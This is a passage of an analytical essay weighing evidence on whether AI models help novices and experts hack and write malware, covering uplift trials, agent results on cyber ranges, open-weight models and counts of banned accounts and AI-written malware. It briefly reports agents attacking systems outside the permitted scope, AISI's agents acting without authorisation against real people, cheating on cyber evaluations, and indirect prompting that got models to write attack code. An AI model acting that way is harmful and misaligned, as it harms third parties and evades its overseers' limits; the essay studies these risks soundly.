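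Even so, Wan and colleagues' results look a lot like RAND's. In both, the less experienced group appeared to gain more, but the gains were too uncertain to rely on, and the model enabled hardly anyone to complete a whole attack. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3 seemed to speed up non-experts only on phases that wouldn't have taken them much longer without it.

"Novice" means different things in the two trials. Meta's non-experts worked for a large technology company and had technical backgrounds, so they may have been closer to RAND's technical participants. Neither trial asked anyone to produce malware, so neither is direct evidence about someone like Hayashi, who couldn't program but obtained ransomware code from chatbots.

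### Understanding other people's programs

Studies of one skill can detect effects that studies of whole attacks miss. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, examines reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. Attackers do this to look for flaws, and defenders do it to understand malware.

The researchers recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one of them, chosen at random, with a model's help. They then explained in writing how to get a secret out of each program. The researchers scored each explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

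With a model, the novices' average rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a statistically significant increase of 98 per cent. The experts' rate hardly changed. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.06 for novices without a model, which would mean a much smaller gain, but that figure seems to be an average that includes their sessions with a model.

This is better evidence than RAND's that models narrow gaps in skill, though the novices already had an average of two years' experience. Basque and colleagues also say that novices with a model matched the experts, because they found no significant difference between them. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference, just as RAND's trial could have missed real uplift.

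Nine of the ten people who did best with a model asked all their questions about a piece of code the first time they looked at it. This timing resembles RAND's onboarding effect. Asking early may have helped them, or the best analysts may have had fewer questions later.

The models were much worse at finding flaws. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw because a model had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on that code. Participants who asked the models to look for flaws generally understood the programs less well. Most participants used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and finding flaws is one of the skills that have improved most since then. The study is therefore better evidence about how people use explanations than about how well today's models find flaws.

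### Penetration testers with a coding agent

The clearest gains come from a trial that gave people a coding agent. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which organisations let people attack their systems to find weaknesses that need fixing. The researchers put 40 participants into 20 pairs, matched mainly by penetration-testing experience. In each pair, one randomly chosen person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

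| | With the agent | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of weaknesses demonstrated | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent got the higher score. Everyone broke into the part of the network that was reachable from outside, but most people without a model got no further.

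These groups were half the size of those in the invented example, but the effect was much larger. The share of people who reached the internal network was 15 per cent without AI and 65 per cent with it, a gap of 50 points. The same formula gives a standard error of about 13 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 24 and 76 points. The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, which is a simplification because the researchers matched them. A trial with 20 people on each side can detect an effect that large but would probably miss one of 18 points.

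The difference from RAND's results may not be due to coding agents alone. Yu and colleagues' participants had experience of attacking systems, used a newer model, and could earn points for many separate weaknesses instead of having to complete a fixed chain. The researchers also chose their model partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing. Any of these could have made the effect larger. Yu and colleagues' trial used only one test network and one model, so the size of the effect might not carry over to other settings.

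The agent probably did much of the extra work itself. When Yu and colleagues let it run without a person, it scored 76, higher than the average for people who used it. But it found nothing inside the internal network, while 13 of the people who directed it found something there. One tester moved the agent away from a website where it had stopped making progress, and it then found a way in elsewhere. When working alone, the agent spent its time on that same website. The agent ran alone only once, so luck may have affected the comparison.

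The result is mainly evidence that AI speeds up people who already test systems for a living or as a hobby. With AI, they found nearly three times as many weaknesses in the same time. Some may also have reached the internal network when they couldn't have without AI, but eight hours is too short to tell, since others might have got there without it in a week.

People with the agent also lost some control over what they attacked. Fifteen of these 20 people attacked or scanned systems outside the permitted area at least once, compared with two of the 20 people without the agent. A criminal might not care about permission, but an agent that attacked the wrong system could attract unwanted attention.

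Chatbots may narrow the gap between beginners and experts, but results from one contest suggest that agents may not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, in a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box. Among elite teams, those with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without, but less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not assigned agents at random, so the elite teams that used them may have been better to begin with. Still, it is plausible that chatbots help beginners most by explaining the basics, while agents help experts most because experts know where to direct them and when they are wrong.

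### What the tasks left out

None of these studies asked anyone to write a worm. RAND's participants attacked prepared systems that contained known ways in, and they could see the result of each attempt and try again. A worm has to get into other people's machines, work on many configurations and copy itself, all without anyone there to fix it. Breaking into one machine by hand is useful preparation, but someone could be good at it and still be unable to write a worm.

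Some kinds of malware need few of the skills that RAND tested. Much of the work on the Shai-Hulud worms was ordinary programming with well-documented services, and TeamPCP often started with stolen credentials. A chatbot that hardly helped with RAND's attack chains might help a great deal with that kind of code, so the trial is weak evidence against uplift in malware writing as well as for it.

Elite exploits are even further from what the participants attempted. Finding a flaw that someone has planted in a training system is much easier than finding an unknown one in software on more than 10 million machines. Halstead and Righetti's survey scenario also gave each hacker three months of full-time work, while RAND's participants had eight hours. A longer trial could find more uplift, because a model might help people learn faster, or less, because people without a model would have more time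 to catch up.

The choice of comparison group also limits what the RAND trial can show about beginners. It compared people with AI to people without it, which is the right way to measure whether a chatbot teaches someone to hack. But it doesn't show whether a beginner like the hypothetical Marek would have done just as well with a finished kit.

Participants also had different incentives from criminals, with no victim, no prospect of a ransom and no fear of arrest. Criminals might work harder and longer than volunteers, but they might also avoid a mainstream chatbot because the company keeps records. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

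### Whether the model or the user was the limit

People attacking with a chatbot's help can fail because its advice is bad or because they can't use good advice. Better models would fix the bad advice, but they might not help someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out what the model suggests.

A biology trial from the same period shows how easily these explanations can be confused. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants, 5.2 per cent of people with a model completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the result may not mean that laboratory work requires hands-on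 experience that no chatbot can supply. In the example they illustrate, a 2026 model avoids an error that a mid-2025 model made.

In hacking, there is evidence for both explanations. The invented flaws in Basque and colleagues' study are a clear case of bad advice. Tang and colleagues concluded that people often limited the results in their contest by giving the AI too little information or poor instructions. Experts wrote better requests, while less skilled participants tended to repeat the same request in the hope of a better answer. But a few people who knew little or nothing about such contests used the AI to learn what they needed and solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have attempted, which is a small but direct example of entry.

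A coding agent does much of the work that a chatbot leaves to the user. A novice using a chatbot has to describe the target, copy the suggested commands correctly, recognise errors and report them back. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the errors and tries again. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the best agent working alone scored enough points for second place among the human teams.

Yu and colleagues surveyed 159 people who used language models for penetration testing, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Only 8.8 per cent mainly used a chatbot, while more than half mainly used general coding agents. VoidLink's developer and GTG-20006 also worked with agents, so RAND's trial tested chatbot use when the most capable malware authors had already begun to abandon it.

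The models have also changed a great deal since RAND's trial, whose participants used models available in August 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network for testing AI hackers (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Before then, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND had given the trial's challenges to a coding agent, which solved every one.

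## The same challenges given to coding agents in 2026

Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to the coding agent Claude Code a few months after the trial, using two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in usage fees. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

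The volunteers in the trial probably failed on the harder chains because their models were weaker and they had to work through a chatbot. The agent's success all but rules out another explanation, that those challenges required experience no model can supply. RAND changed the models and the way of using them at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Running Claude Code with one of the 2025 models would help separate the two effects.

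The times and costs need a small caution because at least one run began with some of the work already done. One model used progress that a different model had made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a danger for organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in.

### Why the agent test is not a trial of uplift

RAND's new test measured what an agent can do almost alone, not how much it helps a person. One proposal, summarised on PREreview, a site for reviews of scientific papers, is to run experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI. RAND has tested all three on these challenges, but with different generations of AI.

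| Who attempted RAND's challenges | Result |
|---|---|
| People without AI | Almost nobody finished the harder chains |
| People with 2025 chatbots | Almost nobody finished the harder chains |
| A 2026 coding agent, run by researchers | Solved everything |
| Novices with a 2026 coding agent | Not tested |

The last row matters most for entry. A novice using the agent could do worse than the agent alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them.

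Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people with no security expertise can now solve all these challenges in under an hour, if they can install Claude Code. The instructions support this, since they were plain enough for a novice to have typed. But the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a stalled process. A novice might mistake the stall for failure and give up. A chatbot could help with this fairly small obstacle, so the claim is probably right for many people who are comfortable with computers.

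They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Previously, they write, "script kiddies" (unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs) couldn't exploit even a known flaw until someone more skilled had written the code. An agent can write and run that code on demand. How much this adds depends on the flaw. If working code is already public, the hypothetical Marek could download it, and the agent mainly helps him get it to run. If no working code is public, the agent may get him into a system he couldn't otherwise enter.

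The evidence for this broader claim is weaker. Nobody built a worm in RAND's test, and its targets had no defenders trying to detect or stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and add that AI may be helping defenders too, which such challenges don't measure.

### Novices with code from a model

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested novices, though with code from mid-2025 models. They designed eight attack tasks that a beginner with few resources might realistically try, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. They then asked ten models for help in an indirect way that rarely led to refusals, and most of the models produced functionally complete code. The same models identified the danger when the researchers asked about it separately.

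Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with code from a model or with only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet. The 95 per cent interval is 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the effect is statistically significant but could be slight or substantial.

A second analysis compared results task by task and was less conclusive. It estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would get further than a randomly chosen person without it. A chance of 0.5 would mean the code made no difference. The estimate was 0.59, with a range from 0.46 to 0.72, which includes 0.5. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance to having only eight tasks to compare.

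The code group did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code were useless and each task were a coin toss, the chance of seven or more results in its favour would be:

(8 + 1) / 2<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3.5%

There are eight ways to get exactly seven and one way to get all eight. Many people attempted several tasks, so the results aren't independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest.

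Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among those who completed tasks in both settings, people below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Luck may explain part of this. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, some of those near the bottom had done worse than usual and would have improved anyway.

Even so, this is better evidence than RAND's trial that models help beginners do things they otherwise couldn't. But it covers only progress through deliberately simple tasks, not completed attacks.

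### From single challenges to whole networks

The International AI Safety Report's statement in early 2026 that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as reported by TechInformed, was out of date within months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker has to link many steps across several machines. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, which RAND had used, averaged 16, so an agent that can solve all of RAND's challenges may still get only halfway through a company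 network.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a range focused on industrial control systems, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

The institute also tracks the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, that is the difference between growing 2.8-fold and growing 5.9-fold:

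2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8 and 2<sup>12/4.7</sup> ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is unclear because they solved nearly all the longest tasks, and only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. Some scores may also be too high, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

For worms, the ability to write exploits matters more than the ability to cross a prepared network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months.

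Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Skill at finding flaws matters for GovAI's threshold, which requires a moderately skilled person to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

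By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because the models had to find routes its designers had not planted, this is better evidence about real networks than the earlier results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

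### What a stranger can get from these models

The institute ran the Astra models without their cyber safeguards, so its results show what the models can do, which is more than someone who opens an OpenAI account will get. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how a determined criminal would fare over several weeks.

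Developers limit some help to users they have vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, many of whose requests were often refused before. Anthropic likewise limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

RAND's researchers used public models, so safeguards evidently didn't stop the agent from finishing. But capture-the-flag challenges are a legitimate exercise, and the same models might refuse to attack a real company.

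Someone whose request is refused can turn to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

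Later that month the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release for download. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A model like this could probably solve many of RAND's challenges, though RAND tested only Claude.

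| Model | Result on a cyber range | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones: 16 of 32 steps on average | The public, with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones: solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Selected organisations |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones: 11 steps on average | Anyone who downloads it |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones: 17 steps on average, solved in 1 of 10 attempts | Anyone, once Moonshot releases it |
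| GPT-6.2 Astra (safeguards off) | Zero Energy: solved in every completed run | The public, but only with safeguards on |

The gap was much wider for exploits. CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most capable models wrote exploits that could run code of the attacker's choice for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. These exploits still fall short of an elite exploit because they work only inside the browser's protective sandbox.

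Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that safeguards won't work in the long term because people will pass around open models that are "just as good as the frontier models". The tests from the same month contradict the claim that open models are already that good. The prediction could still come true, since open models with a lag of four to seven months would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that the past lag doesn't show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

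### What the user still has to do

Because an agent carries out the technical steps itself, the user's skill mainly affects the decisions that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has ten technical steps and one decision, such as choosing a suitable target. An expert gets each technical step right 90 per cent of the time and the decision right 80 per cent of the time. A novice gets them right 50 and 40 per cent of the time. An agent gets each technical step right 95 per cent of the time, whoever is using it.

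| Who does the technical steps | Expert's chance of success | Novice's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.9<sup>10</sup> × 0.8 ≈ 28% | 0.5<sup>10</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 0.04% |
| The agent | 0.95<sup>10</sup> × 0.8 ≈ 48% | 0.95<sup>10</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 24% |

The expert is about 700 times as likely as the novice to succeed when both work alone, but only twice as likely when both use the agent. The second gap would be wider if experts also directed the agent better than novices do, as the Hack The Box contest suggests they might.

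Skilled people can also put their knowledge into software for others to use. The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) ranked 18 American and Chinese models as attackers. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding attack software changed the ranking. Criminals already use such software. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers combining automated tools built for authorised testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

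Users still have to do most of the work of choosing a target and breaking in. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, and the tester sets the goal. In Booz Allen's harder test, which gave the models no stolen credentials, only Claude Mythos broke in and took control. A novice with a weaker model might therefore have to buy or steal a password first, and would still need to know which victims were worth attacking.

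Results are easy to judge in a capture-the-flag challenge, because finding the hidden token proves success. Real attacks seldom offer such clear proof, and a beginner may not recognise a false alarm like the four in curl. This may become less of a problem, since Epoch AI notes that a model that writes good exploits can use them to check whether a flaw is real. Supervising an agent is difficult even for specialists. During a routine test, AISI's own agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

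Agents have made less progress at staying hidden. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a 100 per cent success rate at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so an agent could do well on them with methods that a security team would notice at once.

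Strong defences still seem to make a large difference. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which includes attacking such targets without human help. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated defender cut AI attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but the company is promoting its own technology.

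Many organisations have no such defences, and an attacker who can choose among thousands of victims can avoid those that do. The NCSC said in November that the attackers it was seeing gained speed, scale and persistence from their tools, at lower cost, but no new capability, and that they exploited no new weaknesses. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models had changed the risk for all organisations.

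## Counting AI-assisted malware authors

If language models let beginners write malware, the number of people who write it should rise. Nobody keeps a register of malware authors, so researchers count things that are easier to see, such as banned accounts, suspicious files and reported break-ins. All of these can increase while the number of authors stays the same.

### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Of these accounts, 560 (67 per cent) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

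The 67 per cent is a share of people whom Anthropic had already caught misusing Claude, and the company chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them. It isn't an estimate of how many malware authors use a model. The category is also broad and includes custom scripts and tools for managing accounts automatically. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the 560 were trying to write a worm.

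Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. The researchers added them instead because they wanted to notice worrying cases even when one part was missing. Their example is an inexperienced user who means no harm but, while playing with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that a worm could use. Multiplication would give this account a score of zero, while addition still flags it.

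Adding the scores makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the total is a poor measure of uplift because an expert spy could score high on threat and impact even if Claude had contributed little.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues write that the majority of accounts in the second half scored medium. Taken literally, that leaves at most about 6 per cent for the two highest tiers, so the rise does not indicate a surge in high-risk accounts.

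Activity in the category that includes malware development fell by 12 per cent between the two halves, while searches for user accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent. The people Anthropic caught were shifting from using Claude to prepare attacks towards using it to carry them out.

### How better detection can look like growth

Guru and colleagues also claim that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but their main evidence is the rising share of riskier accounts. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise, but it could explain all of it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in each half of the year, 800 for simple work and 200 for riskier work. Halfway through the year, the company gets better at catching the riskier group.

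| | People | Share caught | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, simple work | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| First half, riskier work | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second half, simple work | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Second half, riskier work | 200 | 50% | 100 |

Riskier accounts make up 40 of 120 bans (33 per cent) in the first half and 100 of 180 (56 per cent) in the second. These are the same percentages Anthropic found, and the number of bans has risen by half, yet nobody new has started misusing the model. Misuse can also grow without changing the riskier share. If both groups had doubled and the company had kept catching the same proportion of each as before, the share would have stayed at 33 per cent despite 1,000 more people misusing the model.

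Anthropic could reduce this problem by running its current detection methods on any older logs it still has, so that it counted both halves in the same way. It would still need to find out what people could do before they used Claude, because somebody who first appears in its records in 2026 may have been writing malware for ten years.

### Stolen and resold access

The number of accounts used to write malware may not match the number of people writing it, because one criminal could use several customers' accounts or share one with others. Customers can connect their own programs to a paid model with an API key, a secret code that charges the use to their account. Anthropic found that criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters had stolen such keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

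Newcomers who can't get an account, or don't want to give an AI company their name, could buy access from a reseller. The UK's NCSC lists illegal resellers among the sources that attackers now use. The model may still refuse a reseller's customer, but the company has more trouble identifying the user, which makes monitoring and bans less effective.

The buyers may already have experience with malware, though. Experienced criminals have at least as much reason to hide their identity as beginners do, and more money to spend. Payment records could help researchers count buyers, as when Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to WormGPT, but they don't show whether a buyer could already program.

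### Files that look as if a model wrote them

The security company Arctic Wolf counted files instead of accounts. It searched several malware collections, covering February 2025 to February 2026, using automatic rules that look for traces of language models, and 22,331 files matched. It concludes that AI "is expanding who can build malware".

Many of the rules look for stylistic traces like those analysts found in the first Shai-Hulud worm. Emojis in batch files, which are simple Windows scripts, account for 30 per cent of the matches, and emojis in other code for another 9 per cent. Some of these matches are probably wrong, since people use emojis too. Another 8 per cent come from a rule for programs that call a model while they run, but calling a model isn't evidence that one helped write the program.

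Arctic Wolf's analysts examined 92 of the files themselves, about 0.4 per cent of the total. They chose files that covered the main scripting languages and included unusual behaviour and distinctive markers. Because the sample wasn't random, it can't be used to estimate how often the rules were wrong. If the analysts had found no mistakes in 92 randomly chosen files, they could have concluded that the rules were probably wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time.

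The rules also miss authors who remove the traces of AI use. If skilled authors do this more often than less skilled ones, the files the rules detect will make AI-assisted authors look less skilled than they are.

Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4 per cent of the files to known groups or targeted attacks. It attributes the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors", but an unknown author could be a beginner or an expert. Signature-based antivirus products had detected nothing in 39 per cent of the files. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign of new or evasive malware, but a harmless script containing emojis would also go undetected.

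The files that couldn't run are better evidence of inexperience. Arctic Wolf found a small number of these, and many failed because they tried to load Mimikatz, a well-known Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. Anyone who ran such a file would have got an error immediately, so the people who wrote these files had probably copied a model's answer without understanding it.

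These failures suggest that beginners are trying to write malware with models but don't show that they are succeeding, so a count of new authors would have to leave the failures out. Arctic Wolf sees the failures as part of a learning process in which people keep asking until the code works. That is plausible, but its report doesn't trace any author from a broken file to a working one.

Three of the 14 main malware families in the report can supposedly spread by themselves. One is a worm that gets into servers with weak or no passwords and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. Its code repeatedly refers to DeepSeek, and Arctic Wolf thinks DeepSeek's model wrote all of it. The worm can spread, but bugs stop it from hiding as intended. The second family combines a worm with a data wiper, and the third is an imitation of WannaCry that spreads on USB drives.

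Arctic Wolf doesn't describe an outbreak caused by any of the three or identify their authors. The DeepSeek worm still suggests that a model can write a simple worm that works. Its author could probably have adapted an old one instead, because people wrote worms that guess passwords long before language models existed.

#### The monthly totals

Arctic Wolf also reports a surge in malicious files after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its monthly count rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March. But the count includes no months before the release for comparison, and the company warns that the monthly figures are incomplete.

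The number of files shows no lasting growth in the later months. It averaged about 1,870 a month from March to August 2025 and about 1,760 from September to February 2026, although models improved a great deal over that year. If better models had steadily brought in new authors, the number should have grown, unless newer models leave fewer traces or authors have learned to remove them.

Counting kinds of malware instead of files could still overstate the number of authors. Threat analysts say hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). An author who once reused one program against a dozen victims might now write a dozen programs, which an analyst could mistake for the work of several people.

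### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes.

Reports from earlier in the autumn make the timing less clear. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. These accounts could all be right if victims reported the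 autumn attacks late, or if attackers had switched to AI tools without attacking much more often overall.

The NCSC said that the tools gave attackers no new capability, but according to Martin it also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if the officials meant that attackers could do familiar things faster and more persistently.

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives figures from Japan's privacy regulator on breaches caused by unauthorised access. The table converts them into daily rates.

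| Period | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. The 2026 figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the real number of breaches was probably higher. The regulator's totals don't show how many attacks used AI, although *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, says that many did.

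One attack can lead to many breach reports, because a break-in at one supplier can affect many of its customers. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outside services, such as companies that send emails for others. In one case Anthropic investigated, a criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If 200 Japanese companies had each reported a breach from one such attack, that attack would have accounted for almost a quarter of the early October total.

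The third warning came on 5 December. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns back to at least October and describes attackers using ARTEX, an AI security-testing tool, and similar software. "Super intelligence" means AI in this warning. An executive order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Skinner also reports that the FBI did not name any groups or announce any arrests.

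The FBI gave no number of incidents, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. By 24 November there were 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the tool disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. This is closer to a count of users than anything else in the autumn evidence, but some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and one person can run several. ARTEX had only come out in July, so the count would have risen from almost nothing whether its users were beginners or experienced hackers trying a new tool.

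### More attacks, more attackers and more worms

Existing attackers could have caused a fivefold rise by themselves. In the Seoul case, police say the alleged ringleader went from two or three break-ins a month to about 40 after he adopted AI. Suppose a country has 100 attackers who each manage three break-ins a month, for a total of 300. If 32 of them sped up as much as he did, the total would be:

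68 × 3 + 32 × 40 = 1,484

That is almost five times as many break-ins, with no new attackers. About 400 newcomers working at the old rate would have had the same effect. The Seoul ringleader may be an extreme case, so the calculation shows only that attacks can rise sharply without an increase in the number of attackers.

Some of the autumn evidence fits this explanation. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. Their growing use of agents isn't evidence that the groups are new. States were also behind much of the serious activity before the autumn. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked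 to states.

Loui also described an attack that a beginner might have been able to carry out. Someone chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, without telling it where to look or how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The simple instructions suggest that the attack needed little skill, but the attacker may still have been skilled.

The FBI warns that attackers are bypassing traditional malware and using stolen machine credentials, which let them blend in with an organisation's normal activity. These attacks don't require anyone to write malware, so the number of attacks could rise even if the number of malware authors fell.

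The autumn warnings don't show that there are more worms, because they are about agents that people aim at chosen targets. Shai-Hulud did reappear in September and October, but at least one of those waves reused an old version. Attack counts can also overstate the number of malware authors, because one author's worm can cause hundreds of breach reports in a day.

### Whether attacks still need sophisticated attackers

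SentinelLABS and Anthropic draw different conclusions about attackers' skill. In December 2025 SentinelLABS concluded that models were making ransomware crews faster without giving them fundamentally new abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

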